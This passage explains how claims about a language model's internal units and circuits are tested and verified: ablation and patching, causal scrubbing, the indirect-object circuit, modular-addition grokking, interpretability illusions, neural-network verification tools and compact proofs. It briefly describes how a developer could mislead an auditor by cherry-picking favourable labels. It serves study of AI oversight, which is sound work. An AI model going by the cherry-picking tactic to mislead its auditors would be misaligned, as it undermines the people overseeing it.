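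The score is the weakest of these. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined 300 of the neuron labels that OpenAI's procedure had rated most highly. Precision, which falls when a neuron fires on texts that don't match its label, was 0.64. Recall, which falls when a neuron fails to fire on texts that do match, was 0.50. The neurons also had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts in their labels. The paper tested neurons rather than dictionary features, so the figures may be worse than a good dictionary would produce, but the same kind of score is used for both.

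Recall matters most for the pathogen unit, and developers find it the hardest to measure. Ladner and Althoff found that even replacing words with synonyms can change which dictionary features are most active.

A dishonest developer could also train many dictionaries with different sizes and random seeds, then present whichever entry has the most reassuring label, all without falsifying anything. Even when the developer is honest, a verifier that trains its own dictionary might find no matching entry, because so many entries differ between runs. Failure to reproduce an entry is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and a verifier would need to test the exact direction the developer presented.

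To test the developer's label, the verifier would have the developer fix the direction and threshold before seeing the test texts, then obtain the unit's activations on texts the verifier chooses. Automatic labelling is now cheap enough for the verifier to write a second label from those activations with a different model. If the two labels disagree, the texts that fit only one of them are good ones to test next. The developer's label is still a useful starting point, because nobody could test 34 million entries without some idea of which to try first.

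## Tests of claims about learned units since 2021

Researchers can use a unit's label to predict how the unit affects the model's output, as well as which texts activate it. They test the predicted effects by changing activations while the model runs. For example, if a unit represents the topic of culturing pathogens and the model uses it to decide whether to refuse, then changing the unit's activation should change when the model refuses, and changing an unrelated part of the model should not.

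### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes the information in a unit. *Zero ablation* sets the unit's activation to 0, and *mean ablation* sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. *Resampling ablation* replaces it with the unit's activation on another, randomly chosen input. *Activation patching* makes the same kind of replacement, but the researcher chooses the other input, usually one that differs from the original in one respect.

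The choice between these can determine the test's result. For example, suppose a model adds two activations, v and u, and refuses when the sum exceeds 4.5. Unit v is 2 on texts about culturing pathogens and 0 on harmless texts. Unit u is 5 on questions and 3 on statements, whatever the topic. Half the texts on each topic are questions. The intact model refuses every pathogen text but also refuses harmless questions, so if both topics are equally common, it decides correctly 75% of the time. A tester wants to know whether u carries information about the topic, which by construction it does not.

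| Value given to u | Pathogen texts | Harmless texts | Correct decisions | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its own (3 or 5) | refuses all | refuses half | 75% | |
| zero | refuses none | refuses none | 50% | u is essential |
| mean (4) | refuses all | refuses none | 100% | u is harmful |
| resampled (3 or 5) | refuses all | refuses half | 75% | u carries nothing about the topic |

Zero ablation breaks the model because the model's threshold relies on u never falling below 3. Mean ablation improves the model by removing the variation that caused its mistakes. Only resampling correctly answers the tester's question. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends resampling because it keeps the unit's usual range of values and breaks only the link between those values and the current input.

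Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the usual patching score for a component k as

Δ(k) = F(x′ with aₖ copied from x) − F(x′)

where F measures the behaviour, x is a "clean" prompt that produces it, x′ is a "corrupted" prompt that does not, and aₖ is the component's activation. In the imaginary model, let x be a pathogen question and x′ a harmless statement. Copying u raises the sum from 3 to 5, so the model refuses, and u appears to carry the topic. If x is a pathogen statement instead, u is 3 in both runs and copying it does nothing, while copying v still triggers the refusal. The badly matched pair misled the tester. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of F can also change which components look most important.

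### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used interventions like these to explain a complete behaviour of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model had to supply the next word in text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The team generated the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

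They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, this averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of only 79.7% on the same task, presumably because it also counts a sentence as wrong when some other word scores higher than both names.

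A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. To see whether the model does this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from its output with *path patching*, which copies a head's activation from another sentence but only along chosen routes, such as the one that leads directly to the output. The other sentence contained three unrelated names, so it had no repetition to detect. They found 26 heads, in seven classes:

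| Class of head | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | word after the first "John" | first "John" | records which name came before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | second "John" | word after the first "John" | provides the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | end of the sentence | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
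| Name mover | end of the sentence | "Mary" | copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | end of the sentence | "Mary" | lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | end of the sentence | varies | copies the name if the name movers are missing |

The team tested some of these labels separately. If name movers copy whatever they attend to, multiplying a name's representation by the head's OV matrix should raise that name's score. With the three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

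The duplicate-token and induction heads could have been passing on either the repeated name or its position. When the team patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that fall. The heads therefore mostly pass on the name's position. A researcher who had looked only at what activates induction heads would not have guessed this, because they are best known for copying tokens.

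When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. The team suspects that the model became able to tolerate such losses because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

### Faithful, complete, minimal

Wang and colleagues scored the whole explanation by comparing F, the average logit difference, between the full model M and the circuit C. In C, they mean-ablated every attention head outside the proposed set, replacing its output with an average. They took these averages over sentences with the same template but three different names. The original sentences all repeat a name, so averages over them would have kept that information.

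**Faithfulness** asks whether |F(M) − F(C)| is small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to still agree after the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖K means "with K removed". Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, each sufficient for the task. A circuit with only one of them is faithful but incomplete, because if that mechanism is removed from both, the model can still do the task and the circuit can't.

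Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. When the team removed random sets or entire classes of heads, the gap stayed small, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then built sets by repeatedly adding the head that widened the gap most. The circuit failed this test, its hardest, with a gap that reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of the sets that exposed the failure combined heads from several classes in ways the team could not interpret.

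**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to be needed. For each head v, there should be some set K for which removing v as well as K gives a clearly different result from removing K alone, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every head passed, but some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference. Other circuits may contain more unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that two of the published circuits it tested could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

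Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so ranking the two by faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation. Random removals easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

The explanation did predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when the other name is repeated too. When the researchers added a middle sentence in which Mary has a good day, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the middle sentence mentioned John a third time instead. The researchers admitted that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

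The circuit also explains little about the MLP layers, which the team left running throughout. Removing any one of them after the first did little damage, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The 87% is therefore a score for the heads working together with unexplained MLP layers.

### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues had to decide what to remove, but in causal scrubbing the explanation determines the interventions. The researcher draws the explanation as a small diagram and states which part of the network corresponds to each step. The procedure then swaps activations in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is correct.

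One of Redwood Research's examples is a network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, part D checks whether either is true, and the third number doesn't matter. A should give the same answer for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so its activation on one should work equally well in a run on the other. The third number can come from any input. Working back from the output, the procedure makes all such swaps in the same run, with values from many inputs, and measures how much of the performance remains. A score of 100% means the loss is as low as the intact model's. In the bracket experiment below, 0% means the loss is what it was when the researchers shuffled the correct answers.

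Redwood tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Its researchers had already worked out an explanation by less systematic means. Two heads checked that the string began with an opening bracket and contained equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and another head checked that no bracket closed before it had opened. The explanation recovered 88% or 84% of the model's performance when it included details of how the model computed one of the checks, depending on which check, and 72% when it included both sets of details. The explanation was roughly right, but it left out some route through the model or misdescribed some of the features.

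In a two-layer attention-only model, Redwood tested the standard explanation that an induction head relies on a previous-token head. On text where induction should help, the explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. This rose to 86% after the researchers let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let its queries and values use the first layer's output at the current position, and treated three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens as a special case.

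The earlier tests of induction heads remain valid, but they checked one prediction at a time. An explanation can pass all of them and still omit much of what the model uses on ordinary text.

The meaning of "35%" or "86%" is less clear. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote in a comment a few months later that he had been wrong to think he could interpret these numbers. He could not say whether an explanation with a middling score was mostly right or basically wrong.

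The method can also give a good score to a wrong or incomplete explanation. If every pathogen text in the data is also written in formal laboratory prose, swapping activations among those texts cannot show whether a unit detects the subject or the style. Leaving out parts that inhibit a behaviour, such as the negative name movers, can make an explanation look better than it is. Redwood proposed letting an adversary add whichever details to the hypothesis lower its score most. This would suit a verifier who distrusts the developer, because an explanation would have to hold up against someone with a motive to refute it.

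Shlegeris later described the core contribution as a set of negative results that led Redwood to abandon interpretability research. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and he advised researchers to judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks. A respondent pointed out that causal scrubbing had been used with some success on small models, and that the explanation of one, a modular addition network, had held up quite well.

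### A network that adds on a circle

In arithmetic modulo 113, numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The model quickly memorised these sums but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it abruptly began getting nearly all of the others right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

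The team found that the network treats each number as an angle. Let wₖ = 2πk/113 for a whole number k. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and the matching formula for the sine.
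3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b))sin(wₖc), and add up the results for several values of k.

Every cosine in the last step reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value would not have been enough in practice, because wrong answers can score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 20 and k = 14, the right answer, 7, scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. If all five cosines count equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores about 1.4.

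Several kinds of evidence support this account. The embedding is concentrated on six frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of them. A weighted sum of cosines at those five frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%.

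The ablations are more persuasive because their results could easily have contradicted the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably. When the team removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been acting as noise. The team also claimed that the output depends on ten directions in the MLP layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers.

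Even here, whether an omitted part of the network matters depends on whether the test measures loss or accuracy. The account ignores a connection that bypasses the network's MLP layer. Removing this connection more than tripled the loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ with zero ablation and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ with mean ablation, but did not change accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation against evidence they had not used to develop it. If the network learns this algorithm gradually, its use of the five frequencies should grow before the sudden improvement on unseen sums. As predicted, the circuit formed first, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. The improvement came afterwards, while the network was losing its memorised answers.

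In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) checked the explanation against four axioms, using ideas from the analysis of computer programs. Two axioms require that each step of the network produce the value the explanation predicts, and that replacing the step with the explanation's version preserve the output. The other two require the same of the whole chain of steps from the input up to a given point, where small errors could accumulate. Nanda and colleagues had offered evidence similar to what the single-step axioms require, but none for the chains. Palumbo and colleagues supplied evidence for all four axioms and concluded that the explanation satisfied them.

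This explanation is about as complete as any for a trained network, but it was helped by unusual conditions, since a tester can run every possible input and each has a correct answer. It also applies to particular networks, not to every network that learns the task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that different training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums.

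A poorly chosen analysis can also make an orderly mechanism look messy. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to a Fourier transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, a few frequencies stand out, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

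### How honest tests mislead

A unit's apparent meaning can change with the texts used to study it. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described this as an interpretability illusion in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron suggested one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. A hypothetical unit that responds to numbered steps with exact quantities could show the same problem. Its top twenty texts would all be laboratory protocols in a collection of biology papers, and all recipes on a cookery site. Either list would look convincing by itself, so a developer who had searched only biology papers could label the unit "culture protocols" in good faith.

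Feature visualisations can be misleading too, and someone who controls the network can make them so on purpose.

Interventions seem safer than lists of examples, but they can create an effect the model never normally produces. This can happen when a researcher patches a single direction within a component and leaves the rest of the component unchanged. Take a component with two neurons, u₁ and u₂, in a model whose output is

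y = r + 2u₂

where r comes from elsewhere in the model and does the real work. On a clean prompt r = 1, and on a corrupted prompt r = −1. Neuron u₁ happens to follow the same pattern, 1 and then −1, but nothing reads it. Neuron u₂ is always 0.

We can now patch the direction that points equally along both neurons. The clean activations are (1, 0) and the corrupted ones are (−1, 0), so they differ by (1, 1) along this direction. Adding that difference to the corrupted activations gives (0, 1), and the output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, exactly as on the clean prompt. The patch worked only by activating u₂, which is inactive on both prompts, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model stores the answer in this direction. Copying the whole component from the clean run, (1, 0), would have left the output at −1 and revealed the mistake.

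Makelov and colleagues raised this problem of dormant pathways in 2023. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found in this way can still predict and control the model's behaviour, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). That is a fair defence if the aim is control. But it doesn't support a developer's claim that the model refuses *because* a certain direction is active, since the refusal may normally have another cause.

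### Eighty-five circuits for one task

Even when an explanation passes without any such illusion, a competing explanation may also pass. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to list nearly every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

The researchers ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates (such as AND and OR) that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 such readings per sub-network, more than 45,000 in all.

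Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for XOR, one that computes "a or b, but not both" and one that computes "a without b, or b without a". They tested each with interchange interventions, which set an intermediate result in the algorithm to its value on another input, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. They found 159 places in the network where one or the other algorithm passed perfectly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind such comparisons.

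The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the benefit levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 valid circuits were found in the last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

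XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from a little added noise, so testing on it rules out few candidate circuits. A circuit for a language task has to produce the right output for thousands of sentences, which should rule out many candidates. But a language model also contains vastly more candidates, and nobody has shown which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should demonstrate it.

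Two papers, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, analysed the same algorithmic task and, without setting out to disagree, proposed incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite both in *Evaluating Explanations*. Both had passed peer review, according to Lan and colleagues, and a third paper concluded that each was partly right.

Common benchmarks could at least stop researchers from choosing a different test for each method. Lan and colleagues mention public leaderboards for interpretability methods that Mueller and colleagues set up in 2025. However, if a benchmark is built on famous results, an AI agent that appears to rediscover one may simply be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including its main classes of head and the index numbers of some heads,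 but attributes the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood and Berkeley.

### What passing supports

Suppose a verifier takes 1,000 pathogen requests that the hypothetical developer's model refuses, replaces the unit's activation with values from harmless texts, and finds that 900 refusals stop. This is good evidence that the unit matters to those 900 refusals. It supports the unit's label only as far as the harmless texts resemble the requests in everything except subject. If the requests ask for instructions and the harmless texts do not, the unit might instead represent "asks for instructions". The 100 remaining refusals show that the model can also refuse by another mechanism, which is reassuring for safety but means the developer's explanation is incomplete.

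The experiment provides much less evidence about coverage. It starts with requests the model refuses and tests what happens when the unit is ablated. The dangerous case is a request on which the unit is already inactive and the model complies. Ablating the unit cannot reveal such requests, so the verifier has to search the model's inputs for them.

The indirect-object circuit looked complete when parts were removed at random, but a deliberate search for the worst removal showed that it was not. When testing internal routes, a verifier should therefore run a similar search and choose which parts to remove, which reference texts to use, and how to measure success. A developer who made those choices could pass the test with an incomplete explanation, even unintentionally.

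## Proofs built on mechanistic explanations

Before the circuits work began, computer scientists were proving how neural networks behave on every input in a specified set, without interpreting any neurons.

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network N, a set X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. The task is to prove that

N(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ X

or to find an input in X for which this is false. For networks built from ReLUs, an exact answer is always possible in principle, because the network is affine within each polytope. If X also has flat sides, finding the largest output in one polytope is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. A program can therefore go through the polytopes one at a time.

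The two-neuron network from the discussion of polytopes is small enough to verify by hand. Its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and that someone wants the smallest upper limit on y.

| Spline code | Output y | Largest value in the square | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | everywhere in the region |
| 01 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | (1, 0) |
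| 10 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 11 | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 | along the edge x₁ = 1 |

The four regions cover the square, so y is at most 1. This proof took four cases for two neurons, but n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

A method that needs less computation bounds each neuron separately. Each neuron is at most 1 on the square, so y is at most 2. This bound is valid but twice as large as necessary, because the two neurons never reach 1 at the same point. The first reaches 1 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, 0).

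Many modern tools start from a compromise. When the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output never exceeds the straight line (z + 1)/2. Both neurons satisfy this condition on the square, so

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁ + ½ ≤ 1.5

Keeping the bounds as functions of the inputs lets x₂ cancel, which lowers the limit from 2 to 1.5. To reach 1, the program has to split the problem by whether the second neuron is active. If it is inactive, y equals the first neuron's output, which is at most 1. Only the active case needs another split, so the proof takes three cases instead of four. Avoiding splits this way matters much more in a network with hundreds of neurons.

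### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Their solver did far better than the worst case on a practical example. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, by giving each ReLU separate variables for its input and output. During the search, the values of these variables may temporarily violate the ReLU function. The solver repairs these violations as it goes, and splits a ReLU into active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times.

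The example was a set of 45 networks for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. The solver searches for an input that violates a property and proves the property if no such input exists.

One property required that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in certain specified conditions. It held for all 42 networks tested. Another property concerned a distant and much slower aircraft. The solver proved it for 41 networks, using about 110 hours of computation and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. For a third property, it found a counterexample, an input for which one network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to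 replace. The solver often needed to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs to settle the rest. Splitting all 300 would produce about 10⁹⁰ cases.

Solvers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools. First place went to α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds like the ones above with splitting, and runs on graphics processors. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

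The largest network on the competition's list was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Parameter counts can be misleading, because two other benchmarks included networks with nearly 70 million parameters but allowed only five inputs to vary in one and two in the other. The two vision transformers in a benchmark with 3,072 varying inputs had around 70,000 parameters each, and a sentence classifier had about 4,000. The organisers set these networks as problems, and a tool could time out on any of them. Language models in commercial use have billions of parameters.

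The properties are also narrow. Much of this work concerns *local robustness*, which means that every input within a small distance δ of one particular input x receives the same label. A proof for one photograph does not apply to the next. Katz and colleagues could prove a global version only for small networks, because it requires comparing two copies of the network over all pairs of nearby inputs.

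Anyone who relies on such a tool also has to trust its code. A reported counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a reported proof may involve millions of steps. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Rounding is another difficulty, because many tools reason about exact real numbers while computers run networks with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on an input very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

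### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A general-purpose verifier works from a network's architecture and weights, without an explanation of what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation could make a proof shorter. For example, if a researcher knows that a model ignores the order of its inputs, a proof should not have to consider every ordering.

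Their theorems all have the form

E₍ₗ,ₜ₎∼D [ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

The theorem states that the model M has an average score of at least b on labelled inputs drawn from a probability distribution D. Each input t has a correct label l, and f scores the model's output. The team used accuracy as the score, so f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The proof has two components. C is a program that computes a number from a model's weights. Q is a mathematical argument that, for any model M′ of the same architecture, C(M′) never exceeds the true average score of M′. Running C on a particular model's weights therefore gives a valid lower bound b on that model's average score. Q is short compared with the list of weights, so the team measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C.

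This division helps a verifier who distrusts the developer. Because Q holds for every set of weights, a mistaken explanation of the model can result in a low b but not a false theorem. A verifier with access to the weights can check Q once and run C without deciding whether the explanation is right. If the developer retrains the model, the verifier only has to run C again.

### How a small transformer finds the largest of four numbers

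The test case was a transformer with one attention layer, one head and no MLP. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. All 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, can be checked. The team trained 151 copies from different random starts, and their average accuracy was 0.9992.

They explained the models with the method Elhage and colleagues used for attention heads, which separates where a head attends from what it copies. The attention score rises almost linearly with the size of a number, by about 1.24 for each increase of 1, and hardly depends on which number comes last. After the softmax, each number therefore gets about 3.5 times (e^1.24) as much attention as a number smaller by 1. Given 17, 40, 42 and 5, the head puts about 92% of its attention on 42 and nearly all the rest on 40. The copying part then raises the output score of whatever number the head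 attends to.

The copying is unreliable for numbers below about seven, but only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such numbers. Neither position nor the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the head, has much effect.

The brute-force proof needs no explanation. It runs the model on every input, takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy.

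A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take an input whose largest number is M, and a wrong answer j. Leaving position aside, let mⱼ(t) be the amount by which attending to t favours M over j, including the contribution of the direct path, and let s(t) be the attention score of t. The model prefers M to j exactly when

Σᵢ exp(s(tᵢ)) mⱼ(tᵢ) > 0

Each number in the input adds its own term to the sum. Replacing the numbers in the middle with copies of whichever one contributes least can only lower the total. If the model still gets that harder input right, it also gets the original right, so checking (12, 50, 31, 20) reduces to checking inputs such as (12, 50, 12, 20) and (31, 50, 31, 20).

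The proof then has to consider only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose the three. The team called this proof cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 0.953 on average across the models.

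### Worst cases in place of the unexplained parts

The team's even shorter, sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by relying on the explanation that larger numbers receive more attention. If all the other numbers are far enough below the largest, they receive little attention, so the proof can assume their worst possible effect and still conclude that the model answers correctly. If another number is too close to the largest for this to work, the proof counts the input as wrong. In one model, this left out 6.9% of inputs.

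A straightforward search for suitable gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof. But the finished proof only has to list the gaps and check them, so the developer could do the search and leave the verifier with only the quick check.

Gross and colleagues describe their method as *pessimal ablation*. It replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that make the model perform worst, which the ablations in the previous section do not do. If the model still answers correctly, the omitted part cannot make it fail.

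The worst cases for different parts of a model may be unable to occur together, as in the two-neuron network. For example, one part might add 10 to a score and another subtract 10 when the last number is even, with both effects reversed when it is odd. The total is always zero, but adding the two parts' separate minimums gives −20. The team reduced this kind of gap by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the two minimums. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound fell from 0.702 to 0.349.

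They tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives average bounds for some of them, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 (exact) | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
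| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores and direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic attention scores | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention scores and direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

Even a guarantee of 0.283 is meaningful, because random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.016. The cubic bound of 0.953 is much weaker than it looks next to the true accuracy. The average model fails on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, but the bound allows as many as 790,000 failures.

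The strategies in the last four rows save little or no computation over the plain sub-cubic proof at this model size, but parts of the work they require grow more slowly as the model gets larger. None of the strategies shortened the proof for the copying part, which the team could describe but could check only by multiplying out its matrices.

The advantage over brute force is clearer for longer inputs. For inputs of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 0.884.

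### Measuring how much an explanation leaves out

*Unexplained dimensionality* is the number of values a proof still has to look up in the model after assuming the explanation's structure is correct. The brute-force proof treats the model as an unknown function that gives 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, so it has to look up 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof assumes the model consists of attention scores, copying and a direct path, each a 64 by 64 table. With two small tables for position, the total is 12,800 values, or about 2¹⁴.

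Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Some of the proofs treat the attention score as depending only on the size of the number. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher for models to which this description was more faithful, though the trend was loose.

Across all the strategies, the pattern reverses, and those that use more understanding give worse bounds. The team attributes this to compression. An explanation that replaces a large table with a simple rule loses whatever the rule doesn't capture, and the proof has to use a worst-case bound for that part.

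A compact proof is therefore a demanding test of an explanation. A low bound can expose a gap that an average faithfulness score would hide. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, and considered compact proofs promising because they take many of the criteria into account. An explanation that fits the model better gives a tighter bound, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

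### How small errors become empty bounds

The attention scores in the Max-of-4 model come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the largest, best-understood components and, for one model, estimated in several ways how much the remainder could change the scores. On the same scale, changing a number by one changes its score by about 7.

| Method | Largest error in a score difference | Equivalent in steps |
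|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Bound row by row, after multiplying some of them | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest stretch of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Bound row by row, without multiplying any | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

The actual error is about a quarter of a step, so it rarely affects which number gets the most attention. The last method allows for an error of 390 steps, but two numbers can differ by at most 63, so a proof that used it would guarantee nothing.

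The estimates grow because each matrix can stretch some directions much more than others, and the largest stretches are multiplied as if the direction one matrix stretches most were also the one the next matrix stretches most. These directions rarely line up in the trained model, but the team had no short argument to show this. The only way they found to rule out alignment was to multiply the matrices, which a compact proof is supposed to avoid.

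If the attention scores may be wrong by 14 steps, a proof can rely on them only when the other three numbers are at least 14 below the largest. That is true of roughly (50/64)⁴, or 37%, of inputs, which is close to the accuracy of about 30% guaranteed by the quadratic proofs, the weakest results.

Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose each layer can enlarge an incoming error by a factor K and adds a new error δ of its own. The bound on the error after layer l is then

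εₗ = K εₗ₋₁ + δ

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.03 after two layers and about 43 million after 32. These values are invented, but any K above 1 gives exponential growth. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why the errors in a network do not build up. If they are right, better explanations of the parts would not be enough to produce useful worst-case proofs for large models.

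### Groups, MLP layers and a small language model

The Max-of-4 models had no MLP layers, which perform much of a language model's computation. Gross and colleagues said they would next try one-layer transformers with ReLU MLPs trained on modular addition, and Yip and colleagues studied such models in 2024.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that learn group operations, such as finding the single shuffle of a deck that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. Two earlier papers had proposed incompatible mechanisms for this task. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed explanation of these networks gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. One could therefore choose between two plausible explanations by turning each into a proof of the same length and seeing which gives the tighter bound.

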